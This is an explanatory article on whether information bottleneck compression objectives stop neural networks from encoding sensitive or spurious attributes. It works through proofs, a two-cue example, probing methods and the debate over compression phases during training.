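# Whether compression objectives can stop models from encoding information they should not use

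## What a compression objective asks a model to discard

A neural network converts its input into a set of numbers, called a representation, and computes its answer from them. A network that scores loan applications, for instance, converts each form into a few hundred numbers. A representation usually holds more information than the task requires. The representation of a loan application may reveal the applicant's sex even though nobody asked for it, and the representation of a photograph of a cow may record the grass behind the animal. This extra information is a concern because the model may base its decisions on it, and because anyone with access to the representation may be able to read it.

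A compression objective is one proposed remedy. It adds a penalty to the training loss for the total amount of information that the representation carries about the input. This is meant to make training keep the information that helps with the task and discard the rest. The approach appeals to developers because they don't have to list the unwanted properties in advance. Whether it works depends on what the penalty measures, and much of that can be settled with definitions and short proofs before anyone trains a network.

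### The information bottleneck

Write X for the input, Y for the target that the model should predict, and Z for the representation. The entropy H(Y) measures uncertainty about Y in bits; a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows Z. The difference is the mutual information,

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z),

or how many bits knowing Z reveals about Y. It is symmetric, and it is zero only if the two are independent.

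The argument below relies mainly on two rules. The chain rule splits the information Z carries about A and B into two parts, I(Z;A,B) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;B|A), where the last term is what Z reveals about B to someone who already knows A. By the data processing inequality, if a network computes Z from X alone, Z cannot reveal more about anything than X does.

The best-known compression objective is the information bottleneck (IB). *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) poses the problem as a search for a short code for X that preserves as much information as possible about Y. In its running example, speech, the code can discard the sound of the speaker's voice if Y is the transcript, or the words if Y is the speaker's identity. The choice of Y alone determines what is relevant, and no third variable marks some information as off limits.

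In the form used here, training looks for the encoder (the part of the network that maps X to Z) that maximises

I(Z;Y) − β·I(X;Z).

A larger β here means stronger compression. Tishby and colleagues attached β to the other term, so their β is the reciprocal of this one, and a larger value means weaker compression. The tutorial *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) follows the convention used here.

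A piece of information is worth keeping if it adds more than β bits about Y for each bit it adds about X. Z can never contain more information about Y than about X, so the empty representation is optimal when β is one or more. The trade-off is therefore only interesting when β is between zero and one.

### From the principle to a training loss

Both terms of the objective are hard to compute for images or text, because they require averages over every input that could have produced a given Z. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced each term with a bound that a network can optimise. The result is the variational information bottleneck, or VIB.

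The first ingredient is noise in the encoder. For each input x, the encoder outputs the mean μ(x) and spread σ(x) of a Gaussian distribution p(z|x), and the network draws Z from it. This lets the encoder gradually reduce how much each number in Z reveals about x. Without noise, the penalty on I(X;Z) could be useless, because I(X;Z) is infinite for some deterministic networks with continuous inputs, as Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*

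Next comes the term to be maximised, I(Z;Y). It depends on p(y|z), the true probability of each label given the representation, which nobody knows. VIB trains a second network, the decoder q(y|z), to approximate it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL[p‖q] = Σ p·log(p/q), measures how far one distribution lies from another and is never negative. Applied to p(y|z) and q(y|z), that fact gives

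I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)],

where E is the average over the data and the noise. H(Y) is a fixed property of the data, so training can ignore it. What remains is the ordinary classification loss with its sign reversed.

For the penalty term the trick runs the other way. By definition I(X;Z) = E[log p(z|x)/p(z)], and the awkward part is p(z), the blend of the encoder's Gaussians over all possible inputs. VIB puts a fixed distribution r(z) in its place, normally a standard Gaussian with mean zero and spread one. Because KL[p(z)‖r(z)] cannot be negative either, the swap can only raise the total:

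I(X;Z) ≤ E[KL[p(z|x)‖r(z)]].

Combining the two bounds and flipping the sign gives the loss that the network minimises over N training examples:

loss = (1/N) Σ { E[−log q(yₙ|z)] + β·KL[p(z|xₙ)‖r(z)] }.

The network computes z as μ + σ·ε, where ε is sampled from a standard Gaussian that does not depend on the weights, so gradients can pass through the sampling step.

For Gaussians, each coordinate of Z adds ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1) nats to the KL term; dividing by 0.693 converts this to bits. A coordinate with mean zero and standard deviation one for every input adds nothing and is pure noise. For a coordinate to carry information, its mean has to change with the input and its noise usually has to shrink, and both changes increase the KL term.

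The KL penalty can exceed the information actually carried. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It conveys one bit, the sign, almost without error, yet its KL penalty is about 3.3 bits. The excess equals KL[p(z)‖r(z)], the mismatch between the actual distribution of codes and the assumed one. The average penalty is still an upper bound on the information. If it is half a bit on the relevant population, Z cannot carry more than half a bit about anything in the input, however it is decoded.

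Alemi and colleagues trained VIB on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and got their best accuracy with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the bound on I(X;Z) was roughly 10 to 100 bits. Naming one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the bound left room for information the task didn't need. When β rose past about 0.01, the information fell below 3.3 bits and the error rate rose sharply. They separately reported better resistance to adversarially altered images.

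### What compression provably removes

Achille and Soatto gave the central promise an exact form in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017). They call a property N of the input a nuisance if it affects X but is independent of the target Y. The lighting in a photograph is a nuisance if every kind of animal appears equally often in every light. Suppose also that Z is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything X reveals about Y, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Then

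I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the amount by which the information in Z about X exceeds the minimum needed for the task. If I(X;Z) is reduced to that minimum, Z contains no information about the nuisance.

The proof takes four steps.

1. The network computes Z from X alone, so Z cannot reveal more about N and Y together than it holds about X: I(Z;N,Y) ≤ I(X;Z).
2. The chain rule splits the left-hand side: I(Z;N,Y) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N).
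3. Knowing N does not reduce what Z reveals about Y: I(Z;Y|N) ≥ I(Z;Y). To see why, apply the chain rule again to get I(Z;Y|N) = I(Z,N;Y) − I(N;Y). The last term is zero because N and Y are independent, and Z and N together reveal at least as much about Y as Z alone.
4. Therefore I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z). Sufficiency lets us write I(X;Y) for I(Z;Y), and rearranging gives the bound.

Independence enters only at the third step, and everything hangs on it. Replace N with a property S that does predict the target, and I(S;Y) no longer vanishes. The same steps then yield only

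I(Z;S) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) + I(S;Y).

In favourable cases, compression can reduce the difference between the first two terms to zero, but the third term depends only on the data, so changing β does not affect it. There is also a matching lower bound. If the input determines the label and Z is sufficient, then Z determines the label, so Z reveals at least as much about S as the label does. Suppose that past loan decisions went against women more often than against men. The smallest representation that predicts those decisions perfectly is the decision itself, which still reveals something about the applicant's sex.

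Requiring independence from Y excludes most of the properties that developers want removed. A sensitive attribute such as sex or ethnicity is usually a concern because it correlates with the recorded outcome. A spurious feature, by definition, correlates with the target in the training data but does not predict it later. Later work has not relaxed this condition. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) proves a version of the bound for a two-part representation, and that version also requires the unwanted part of the data to be independent of Y.

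The bound can also be loose for a true nuisance. On the MNIST figures above, a sufficient representation of 10 bits exceeds its minimum by nearly 7 bits. It could therefore encode all of a one-bit nuisance, such as whether the pen was thick or thin, without violating the bound, though it need not.

Compression can also remove redundant factors without losing information about the target, Y. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, distinguishes these from nuisances because they correlate with Y, but they add nothing once another factor is known. For example, if people label animals by shape, the background may correlate with the label but adds no information about it once the shape is known. Dropping the redundant factor saves bits, so any β above zero favours dropping it, provided that the encoder fully captures the other factor. This no longer holds if the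 unwanted cue adds even a little information of its own about Y.

### Two cues and a price

A minimal example of this problem has a fair coin as its target Y and two binary cues as its input. The model may use cue A, which matches Y 90% of the time, but not cue S, which matches Y 80% of the time. Given Y, the cues' errors are independent. For now, we assume that the encoder is deterministic and can only keep or drop each cue whole.

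A alone provides 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits about Y, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Encoding A takes one bit. A and S agree 74% of the time, and then both are right with probability 0.973. They disagree the other 26% of the time, and then A is right with probability 0.692. The remaining uncertainty about Y given both cues is 0.74·h(0.027) + 0.26·h(0.308) = 0.364 bits, so together they provide 0.636 bits, which is 0.105 more than A alone. Encoding S as well takes another h(0.26) = 0.827 bits, for the part of S that A does not already predict. S therefore adds 0.105/0.827 = 0.127 bits about Y per extra bit encoded, and the objective favors discarding S when the penalty per encoded bit is higher than that.

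So far the penalty does what its advocates hope. Now let S match Y 95% of the time and change nothing else.

| What Z keeps | Bits about Y when S is 80% reliable | Cost in bits | Bits about Y when S is 95% reliable | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.531 | 1 | 0.531 | 1 |
| S only | 0.278 | 1 | 0.714 | 1 |
| Both | 0.636 | 1.827 | 0.829 | 1.584 |

With the stronger S, adding A to S provides 0.115 more bits of useful information and takes 0.584 more bits to encode, a ratio of 0.197. For any β between 0.197 and 0.714, the best choice is to keep S, the forbidden cue, and discard A, the permitted one. Below 0.197 the encoder keeps both, and above 0.714 it keeps neither. No value of β selects A alone. The formula includes a penalty per bit and a measure of usefulness, but no term for whether a cue is permitted.

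The lower thresholds depend on the restriction to whole cues. A deterministic encoder that may merge input combinations freely can also record the shared value when the cues agree and otherwise record only that they disagree. This code takes fewer bits than keeping both cues and loses little. With it available, the pattern is the same, but the encoder discards the weaker S completely only above a β of about 0.135, and keeps the stronger S instead of the permitted cue only above about 0.230.

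Allowing noise changes more, because a deterministic encoder must keep a cue or drop it, while a noisy one can keep part of it. For a single binary cue, Zaidi and colleagues give the optimal noisy code in closed form, which is to copy the cue and flip the copy at random with some probability q. Flipping A 10% of the time leaves 0.320 bits about Y while retaining 0.531 bits about A. That is more information about Y per bit retained than an exact copy of A gives, so an encoder allowed to add noise will often blur a cue.

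Tishby and colleagues showed that in an optimal code the probability of assigning codeword z to input x is proportional to p(z)·exp(−KL[p(y|x)‖p(y|z)]/β), in the convention used here. Inputs that imply different probabilities for Y therefore get different mixtures of codewords. In the example, all four combinations of the two cues imply different probabilities, so an optimal code that carries any information about Y also carries some about S.

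A noisy encoder can score better by keeping a trace of the forbidden cue. At β = 0.3, well above the value at which a deterministic encoder drops S, the weaker cue, a two-valued noisy code satisfies the optimality equation. It assigns codeword 1 in 99.9% of cases when both cues point to 1, and in 94% of cases when A points to 1 and S to 0. This code scores 0.238 on the IB objective, against 0.231 for copying A and ignoring S. VIB's encoders are noisy, so this example is more realistic than the deterministic one.

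Penalising only the useless part of Z does not help with forbidden cues, though it may well improve generalisation from limited data. Kawaguchi and colleagues use the chain rule to write I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|Y) + I(Y;Z). They call the first term superfluous and describe the usual penalty as an indirect way of reducing it, and several methods now penalise that term directly. Substituting the identity into the IB objective gives (1 − β)·I(Z;Y) − β·I(X;Z|Y), which is equivalent to the direct penalty with a weight of β/(1 − β). The model now discards the weaker S at a weight of 0.145 instead of 0.127, but it still discards cues in the same order.

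*Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (2023) addresses a related weakness of IB. When an input contains several signals that each predict Y almost fully, IB can discard all but one of them at no loss, which is dangerous if the remaining signal later stops predicting Y. The paper adds a variable that absorbs whatever does not correlate with Y, so that every signal that does correlate ends up in Z. This is a sensible way to protect against a cue that stops working, but it is counterproductive when the cue is forbidden, because it ensures that Z encodes any S that correlates with Y.

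### Naming the thing to be removed

The alternative is to specify what the model should discard. A targeted penalty does this by replacing β·I(X;Z) with λ·I(Z;S), which penalizes the information Z carries about one named attribute, S. Alemi and colleagues made this distinction when they compared VIB with the variational fair autoencoder, an earlier method in which the user specifies the sensitive parts of the input. They wrote that VIB can discover the irrelevant parts automatically. That holds for irrelevant parts, but not for sensitive parts that are relevant to the task, as the two-cue example shows.

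In the harder case, S matches Y 95% of the time, and the encoder again chooses among whole cues, now under a targeted penalty. Keeping both cues yields 0.829 bits about Y and exposes one full bit of S. Keeping A alone yields 0.531 bits about Y and exposes 0.416 bits of S, because A and S both follow Y and so predict each other. Once λ exceeds about 0.51, the targeted penalty makes keeping A alone the best choice, which no compression penalty could do. Above about 1.28, the encoder drops A too. A developer who forbids a good predictor has to accept some loss of accuracy.

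Targeted penalties also have drawbacks. Developers have to know in advance which attribute to penalize, and normally have to label it in the training data, so a shortcut that nobody noticed goes unpenalized. I(Z;S) is also as hard to compute as the other information terms, so in practice developers usually train an adversary, a second network that tries to predict S from Z, and reward the encoder when the adversary fails. The encoder can learn to make that adversary fail without removing the information about S from Z.

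### Present, readable and acted on

The weakness of adversaries comes from confusing three meanings of "the model encodes S", as much of this literature does. The phrase can mean that information about S is present in Z, that a particular decoder can read it, or that the model's output depends on it. Compression penalties target whether the information is present, while most experiments measure whether a decoder can read it, and most of the harm occurs when the output depends on it.

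Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the gap between presence and readability precise. Their example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense the messages contain the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would recover them. To an analyst without the key they are worth almost nothing. So Xu and colleagues define information relative to a family V of permitted decoders. For a representation Z and an attribute S, let H_V(S|Z) be the lowest average prediction error, measured as −log of the probability given to the true value, that any decoder in V achieves with access to Z. Let H_V(S) be the same quantity without access to Z. The usable information is the difference,

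I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z).

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible function, but it can be near zero while the mutual information is large if V contains only simple functions. It also violates the data processing inequality, since decrypting a message creates usable information but no information in Shannon's sense.

An adversary is one such family V of decoders. Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then attacked them with other families, on three datasets common in fairness research. The representations generally resisted the kind of network they had been trained to defeat but leaked the attribute to other kinds. VIB's KL penalty has an advantage here because it limits what any decoder can recover. But it limits what decoders can learn about the attribute only when the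 representation holds less total information than the attribute does, and a representation that still has to support a task is seldom that small.

Restricting a model's output to a few numbers also doesn't guarantee that they contain only what the task needs. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images of simple objects to models that handle both pictures and text, and asked for a one-word answer to whether a certain object was present. They then tried to recover other facts about the picture from the logits, the scores a model gives to each candidate for the next word. A linear classifier judged the object's size with 56% accuracy from the top two logits of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and with 81% accuracy from roughly the top seventy, where chance is 50%. Across the models tested, the recoverable information included attributes that the question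 had not mentioned. These models were not trained with a compression penalty, so the result doesn't count against VIB, but it shows that the logits behind a yes-or-no answer can expose much more than the answer itself.

Researchers usually test whether a property is readable from a representation Z by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from Z. Most probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the numbers in Z. A successful probe shows that Z contains information about the property, but a failed probe doesn't rule this out, because a different kind of decoder might find it. Neither result shows whether the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of methods for studying the internals of AI models, notes that activations may hold leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

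In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses the grammatical information it encodes. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions in the representation that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common answer. Then they checked whether BERT's word predictions had got worse. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

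A probe detected whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Deleting that information did not hurt word prediction, which went from 94.0% to 94.2% accuracy. A probe detected coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) with 92% accuracy, and deleting them cut word prediction from 94.1% to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% for the random control. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting the property reduced word-prediction accuracy. These figures come from words that BERT could see. When the experimenters masked the words, as in BERT's original training, deleting the start-of-phrase information lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, somewhat more than the random control did. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the task it is performing.

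Elazar and colleagues assumed that a model cannot be using a property that no probe can read. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give some reason to doubt that. They studied an image model that counts black shapes on a grid. To test which information the model used, they copied internal numbers from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the middle layers, copying the numbers for a single shape could change the count from one to two, although linear probes recovered the count from those numbers only poorly. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying the numbers there did not change the prediction. The middle-layer result shows that information can drive an output even when a standard probe largely misses it. However, it comes from one small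 model on an artificial task, and the probes' poor accuracy there does not mean they performed at chance.

If S is absent from Z, no decoder can read it there and the output cannot depend on it through Z. This is why removal is an attractive goal and why the failure of the nuisance bound for correlated attributes matters. If S is present, a given decoder may or may not be able to read it, and the output may or may not depend on it.

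Whether a model has "acted on" S also depends on which output is examined. In the first pair of cues, A is right 90% of the time and S 80%. If the model is given both, its best guess about Y always follows A, because A is the better bet whenever they disagree. Its accuracy is therefore 90% with or without S, and a test based only on its guesses would show no influence from S. But the model's confidence would be 97% when S agrees with A and 69% when it doesn't. If a bank approves loans only above 80% confidence, S determines which of the applicants favored by A get one.

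## Whether small networks compress by themselves: the dispute over training phases

Ordinary training rewards correct predictions and does not penalise I(X;Z), and a representation that also records irrelevant details can support those predictions equally well. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, nevertheless reported that networks discard much of the irrelevant detail by themselves, in a long late stage of training. If networks in general did this, ordinary training would remove nuisances without a compression penalty, and adding one would only speed up the removal. Researchers have disputed the claim since, mostly using networks of a few dozen neurons, and much of the dispute has been about whether the experiments measured information at all.

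### The information plane

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked training on a chart called the information plane. The horizontal axis is I(X;Z), the information a layer carries about the input, and the vertical axis is I(Z;Y), the information it carries about the label. Each layer has its own Z and so its own point, which moves during training. The point rises as the layer gains information about the label and moves left as the layer compresses, meaning that it loses information about the input. By the data processing inequality, no layer can lie above or to the right of the one before it.

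Their main network had fully connected layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. The hidden neurons applied tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The input was a string of 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread over a sphere, and the label was a yes-or-no property that does not change when the sphere rotates. The 4,096 possible inputs fall into 64 groups of rotated copies. Knowing an input's group is enough to predict its label as well as possible, and identifying the group takes at most 6 bits. The other 6 or more bits only distinguish rotated copies from one another, so they are useless for the task.

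To compute the information, they divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each neuron's output fell into for each of the 4,096 possible inputs. A layer's Z was the list of its neurons' bin numbers, and they calculated both coordinates by counting. They repeated this for 50 networks with different random starting weights and different random training sets. In the main experiment, each training set contained 85% of the inputs.

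In the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand epochs, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. Early in training, all batches pushed the weights in much the same direction. After about 350 epochs, the error was small, and the differences between the batches' pushes were larger than their average push. They argued that the weights then wander at random among settings with low error, which maximises the uncertainty about the input that remains once Z is known.

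They believed that the compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. Overfitting means learning accidental patterns in the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. However, when they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the second phase also removed information about the label, which the task required, and they attributed the resulting overfitting largely to compression.

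### Saturation and the outermost bins

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same result. Then they replaced tanh with ReLU, a more widely used function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU network also did well on new data, but its hidden layers' measured information about the input rose throughout training.

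A model with a single hidden neuron shows why tanh and ReLU differ. The neuron multiplies an input x, drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation one, by a weight w and applies tanh. The output is then sorted into 30 bins of equal width. At w = 1 the outputs spread almost evenly over the bins, and the bin number carries 4.9 bits about x, close to the maximum of log₂ 30. At w = 10 the neuron is saturated most of the time, meaning its output is very near −1 or 1. About 87% of inputs land in the two outermost bins, and the bin number carries only 2.0 bits. As w grows further, the figure approaches one bit, just enough to tell whether x was positive or negative. Weights tend to grow during training, so the measured information in tanh neurons rises and then falls. ReLU has no upper limit, so larger weights spread its positive outputs over more bins and the measured information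 keeps rising.

The fall comes from the bins, not the neuron. Tanh never gives two different inputs the same output, so the exact output identifies x at every value of w. Saxe and colleagues confirmed that the choice of bins matters in the full tanh network. When they narrowed the bins near −1 and 1, where saturated outputs cluster, compression disappeared from most layers. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits, the full entropy of the input.

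They also tested whether noise in the weight updates causes compression by computing each update from the whole training set, which removes batch-to-batch noise. Tanh networks compressed just as much. ReLU networks also shifted from consistent to noisy gradients, but they did not compress. The original argument also has a gap, because random wandering describes how weights vary from one training run to another, whereas I(X;Z) concerns how one trained network responds to different inputs.

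The experiments also did not support a link between compression and generalisation. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the inputs overfitted somewhat but still compressed. Some networks without activation functions, which compute only weighted sums, generalised well and others badly, but none compressed.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount the quarrel that followed on OpenReview, where the Saxe paper was reviewed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that "the authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded with two other estimators and still found no compression in ReLU layers. One of these estimators, kernel density estimation, adds a little Gaussian noise to each activation instead of putting it in a bin. Another group then tried its own estimator on the disputed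 ReLU example and saw both phases.

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) surveyed 20 studies, of which six had observed compression, five had not and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv co-authored one of the five that had not observed it. Geiger found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one.

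### When the true value is infinite

Both sides were trying to estimate I(X;Z), which in these networks cannot vary as the charts showed. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the inputs vary continuously and the activation function is smooth and always increasing, as tanh is. The same holds for leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. Tanh can map two large inputs to values so close to 1 that they agree to ten decimal places, but the values still differ somewhere in the infinitely many places that follow. The theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU, because it maps all negative inputs to exactly zero.

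With a finite list of inputs, I(X;Z) is finite, but for activation functions like tanh it stays constant throughout training. Two inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations, so Z almost always identifies the input. I(X;Z) then equals the entropy of the list, which is 12 bits for the 4,096 patterns.

The estimate is finite and changes only because the analyst adds bins or noise that the network does not have. Geiger shows the effect of bin width with 512 data points that a network has sorted into four equal clusters, one per class. For this same representation, the estimate is close to zero if the bins are so wide that nearly all the points share one, two bits if each cluster has its own bin, and nine bits if each point has its own bin. Shrinking the representation has the same effect as widening the bins, even though the next layer could undo the shrinking by multiplying by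 a constant.

A developer who sees a binned curve fall might conclude that the representation no longer contains information about an applicant's sex, when that information has only moved into digits that the bins ignore. Later layers compute with those digits, and anyone who obtains the activations at full precision can too.

### What the curves were tracking

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, identified what the falling curves reflected by building networks in which I(X;Z) is finite. They added a little Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, during both training and use, and developed an estimator with a proven error bound. Small amounts of noise barely changed an image classifier's accuracy or the representations it learned, so the noisy networks are a reasonable stand-in for ordinary ones.

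Goldfeld and colleagues' simplest case is one noisy tanh neuron with four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. The first three belong to one class and the last to the other. As long as the noise leaves all four outputs distinguishable, the neuron conveys two bits. Training gradually pushes the first three outputs together against the lower limit of tanh. Once the noise hides the differences between them, the neuron conveys only the input's class, which is 0.81 bits for a three-to-one split. They saw the information dip twice, first when the second output merged with the first and again when the third joined them.

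They found the same connection in a noisy version of the Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby network. Information fell when inputs of the same class bunched together and rose when they spread out. Binned entropy rose and fell with it, which suggests that the earlier studies of noiseless networks had measured clustering. Compression therefore does occur in a network with real noise, because noise can permanently erase small differences. A network without noise also forms clusters, but it keeps the differences within them.

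Goldfeld and colleagues then suppressed the clustering by keeping the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stops the weights from growing large enough to saturate the neurons. Compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without this constraint. In the network that compressed, the loss on new data began to rise after about 3,200 epochs while two layers were still compressing, but the constrained network showed no such rise. This is only one comparison on one small task, but it clearly shows that a network can generalise well without compression. Goldfeld and colleagues also built a small leaky-ReLU network that does compress, so compression does not require neurons that saturate at both ends of their range.

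Their image classifier, an ordinary noiseless convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, is closer to the networks that people use. It was trained on MNIST digits. Even with only two bins per neuron, the binned entropy for 10,000 images was about log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, in every layer and at every epoch, so nearly every image kept its own code. Yet in the later layers, images of the same digit ended up closer together than images of different digits. This clustering may make it harder for a decoder that tolerates little noise to read the thickness of a pen stroke, but that information may well still be there.

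### Adaptive bins and exact counts

The complaint about Saxe and colleagues' estimates had some merit. They had set the bins for ReLU using the largest activation in any layer at any epoch. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) showed that the largest activation can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. If every layer and epoch shares the same bins, all of the activations in some layers fall in the lowest bin for part of training, and the estimate misses any change within that bin.

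Chelombiev and colleagues chose new bins for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values. They also built a version of kernel density estimation that scales its noise to the layer's largest activation. Both methods revealed compression in a ReLU network where older methods had shown little or none. Whether the network compressed depended on its random starting weights. In some runs the hidden layers compressed first and fitted the labels afterwards, in others they only gained information, and in others the amount of information hardly changed. The increases and decreases mostly cancelled out when averaged over 50 sets of starting weights, so an average can hide compression in individual networks. A pattern seen in a single run may also not appear in others.

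Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, made compression more dependable by adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights. With it, even the average over 50 ReLU networks showed strong compression late in training, and their accuracy on new data kept improving. Across individual runs without weight decay, however, accuracy had no significant correlation with compression in the hidden layers, only with compression in the final layer, which holds the class probabilities. The adaptive methods also still measure geometry, because they correct for a layer's scale but add bins or noise that the network does not have.

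Lorenzen and colleagues rounded every activation to one of 256 levels (8 bits) during training, so each layer received the same rounded values that they measured. The network therefore could not use any information that rounding removed. The original task has only 4,096 input patterns, so they could run all of them and calculate I(X;Z) exactly instead of estimating it.

The output layer compressed with both activation functions, and so did the last hidden layer with tanh. The other tanh layers stayed nearly constant at high values, and no ReLU hidden layer compressed. In this setting, both the claim that tanh networks compress and the claim that ReLU networks do not were correct, and the activation function made the difference even without the estimation problem.

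Their tests on MNIST are better evidence about whether practical networks remove information. A ReLU network that narrowed to two neurons compressed a little and reached about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and their hidden layers stayed at the maximum information throughout training, even with only 256 levels per neuron, so they lost almost nothing about their inputs. Rounding to 16 levels on the original task destroyed more information but also worsened the fit, which suggests that coarse bins leave out details that an unrounded network uses.

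Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, object that such counts can be unreliable when the data are only a sample. A layer of eight neurons with 256 levels each has about 10¹⁹ possible states. If every image in the sample produces a different state, the measured entropy equals the logarithm of the number of images, whatever the true entropy is. The objection is fair for MNIST but does not affect the original task, where the 4,096 patterns are all the possible inputs. Even on MNIST, the error makes the measured information too low, which strengthens the conclusion that the wide networks kept nearly all of the information, though it could hide modest rises and falls.

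### Work from 2025 and 2026

The idea of two phases still has defenders. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes training as rapid fitting followed by slow compression, and suggests that compression is slow because it is only a side effect of the training method. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) argues instead that fitting and compression happen together at every step and that compression usually comes from the network's architecture.

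The measurement problem remains. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a revised version of the theory and tests it on ResNets, a family of deep image classifiers. When the test uses kernel density estimation instead of bins, neither the revised nor the standard theory yields an interpretable pattern.

Nothnagel and Geiger avoided the problem by studying networks whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. They calculated that 10,000 images are enough for reliable estimates in layers of up to about ten neurons, and mostly used layers of that size. They trained 375 networks on four datasets: the original task, MNIST, photographs of clothing, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of objects. In most experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak.

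This does not confirm the 2017 account, because their measure counts any drop from the peak, whenever it occurs. In the runs they plot in detail, the peak came in the first epoch, when random weights produce many different binary codes. In one CIFAR-10 network, which reached only 53% accuracy, information about the input dropped before information about the label had risen much. That is roughly the reverse of the order Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described.

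Compression also did not predict accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger compared networks of the same design trained with different amounts of weight decay. In one MNIST design, the networks with less information about the input tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of −0.76). In a design with a narrow layer, trained on the clothing images, they tended to be less accurate (+0.86). A plausible reason, which Nothnagel and Geiger offer with some reservations, is that a layer can lose information by dropping either irrelevant details or details it needs, and the total amount of information does not show which it dropped.

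Representations that carry less information about the input can have looser clusters. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) compared information with cluster tightness in about 500 trained models. Some of these used a relative of VIB that penalises only I(X;Z|Y), the information about the input that does not concern the label. In these models, stronger compression went with looser clusters, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between information and looseness on test data. The encoder can satisfy such a penalty by adding noise, which hides the inputs but also blurs the classes. A layer with very tight clusters can still carry a lot of information if its noise is even smaller than the spread within those clusters.

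The correlation was weaker, and in some cases positive, in a second group of models, which had a fixed kind of noise and a training term that directly tightened or loosened the clusters. Adilova and colleagues suspect that a third factor, perhaps how well the model generalises, affects both quantities, and they note that their results depend on the estimators they chose. A chart of clusters cannot replace a measurement of information, even in networks where both are well defined.

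### Which information leaves

Even a perfect measurement of I(X;Z) gives only the total information that the representation Z carries about the input X, and that total can fall while Z still encodes an unwanted attribute. Saxe and colleagues also showed in an experiment that the total can rise while unwanted information disappears.

Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on data with 100 inputs, 30 that influenced the target and 70 that were pure noise. The 70 are nuisances in the previous section's strict sense because they are independent of the target. The layer's total information about its input showed no compression phase. Its information about the 30 useful inputs rose strongly, while its information about the 70 useless ones rose and then fell. This fall happened while the network was still fitting the target, not in a separate phase, and it was not visible in the information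 plane, which plots only the total. To get finite values, the researchers had to assume noise that the network did not have. The fall therefore shows only that the useless inputs came to influence the representation less relative to that noise, though they may still have been present in it.

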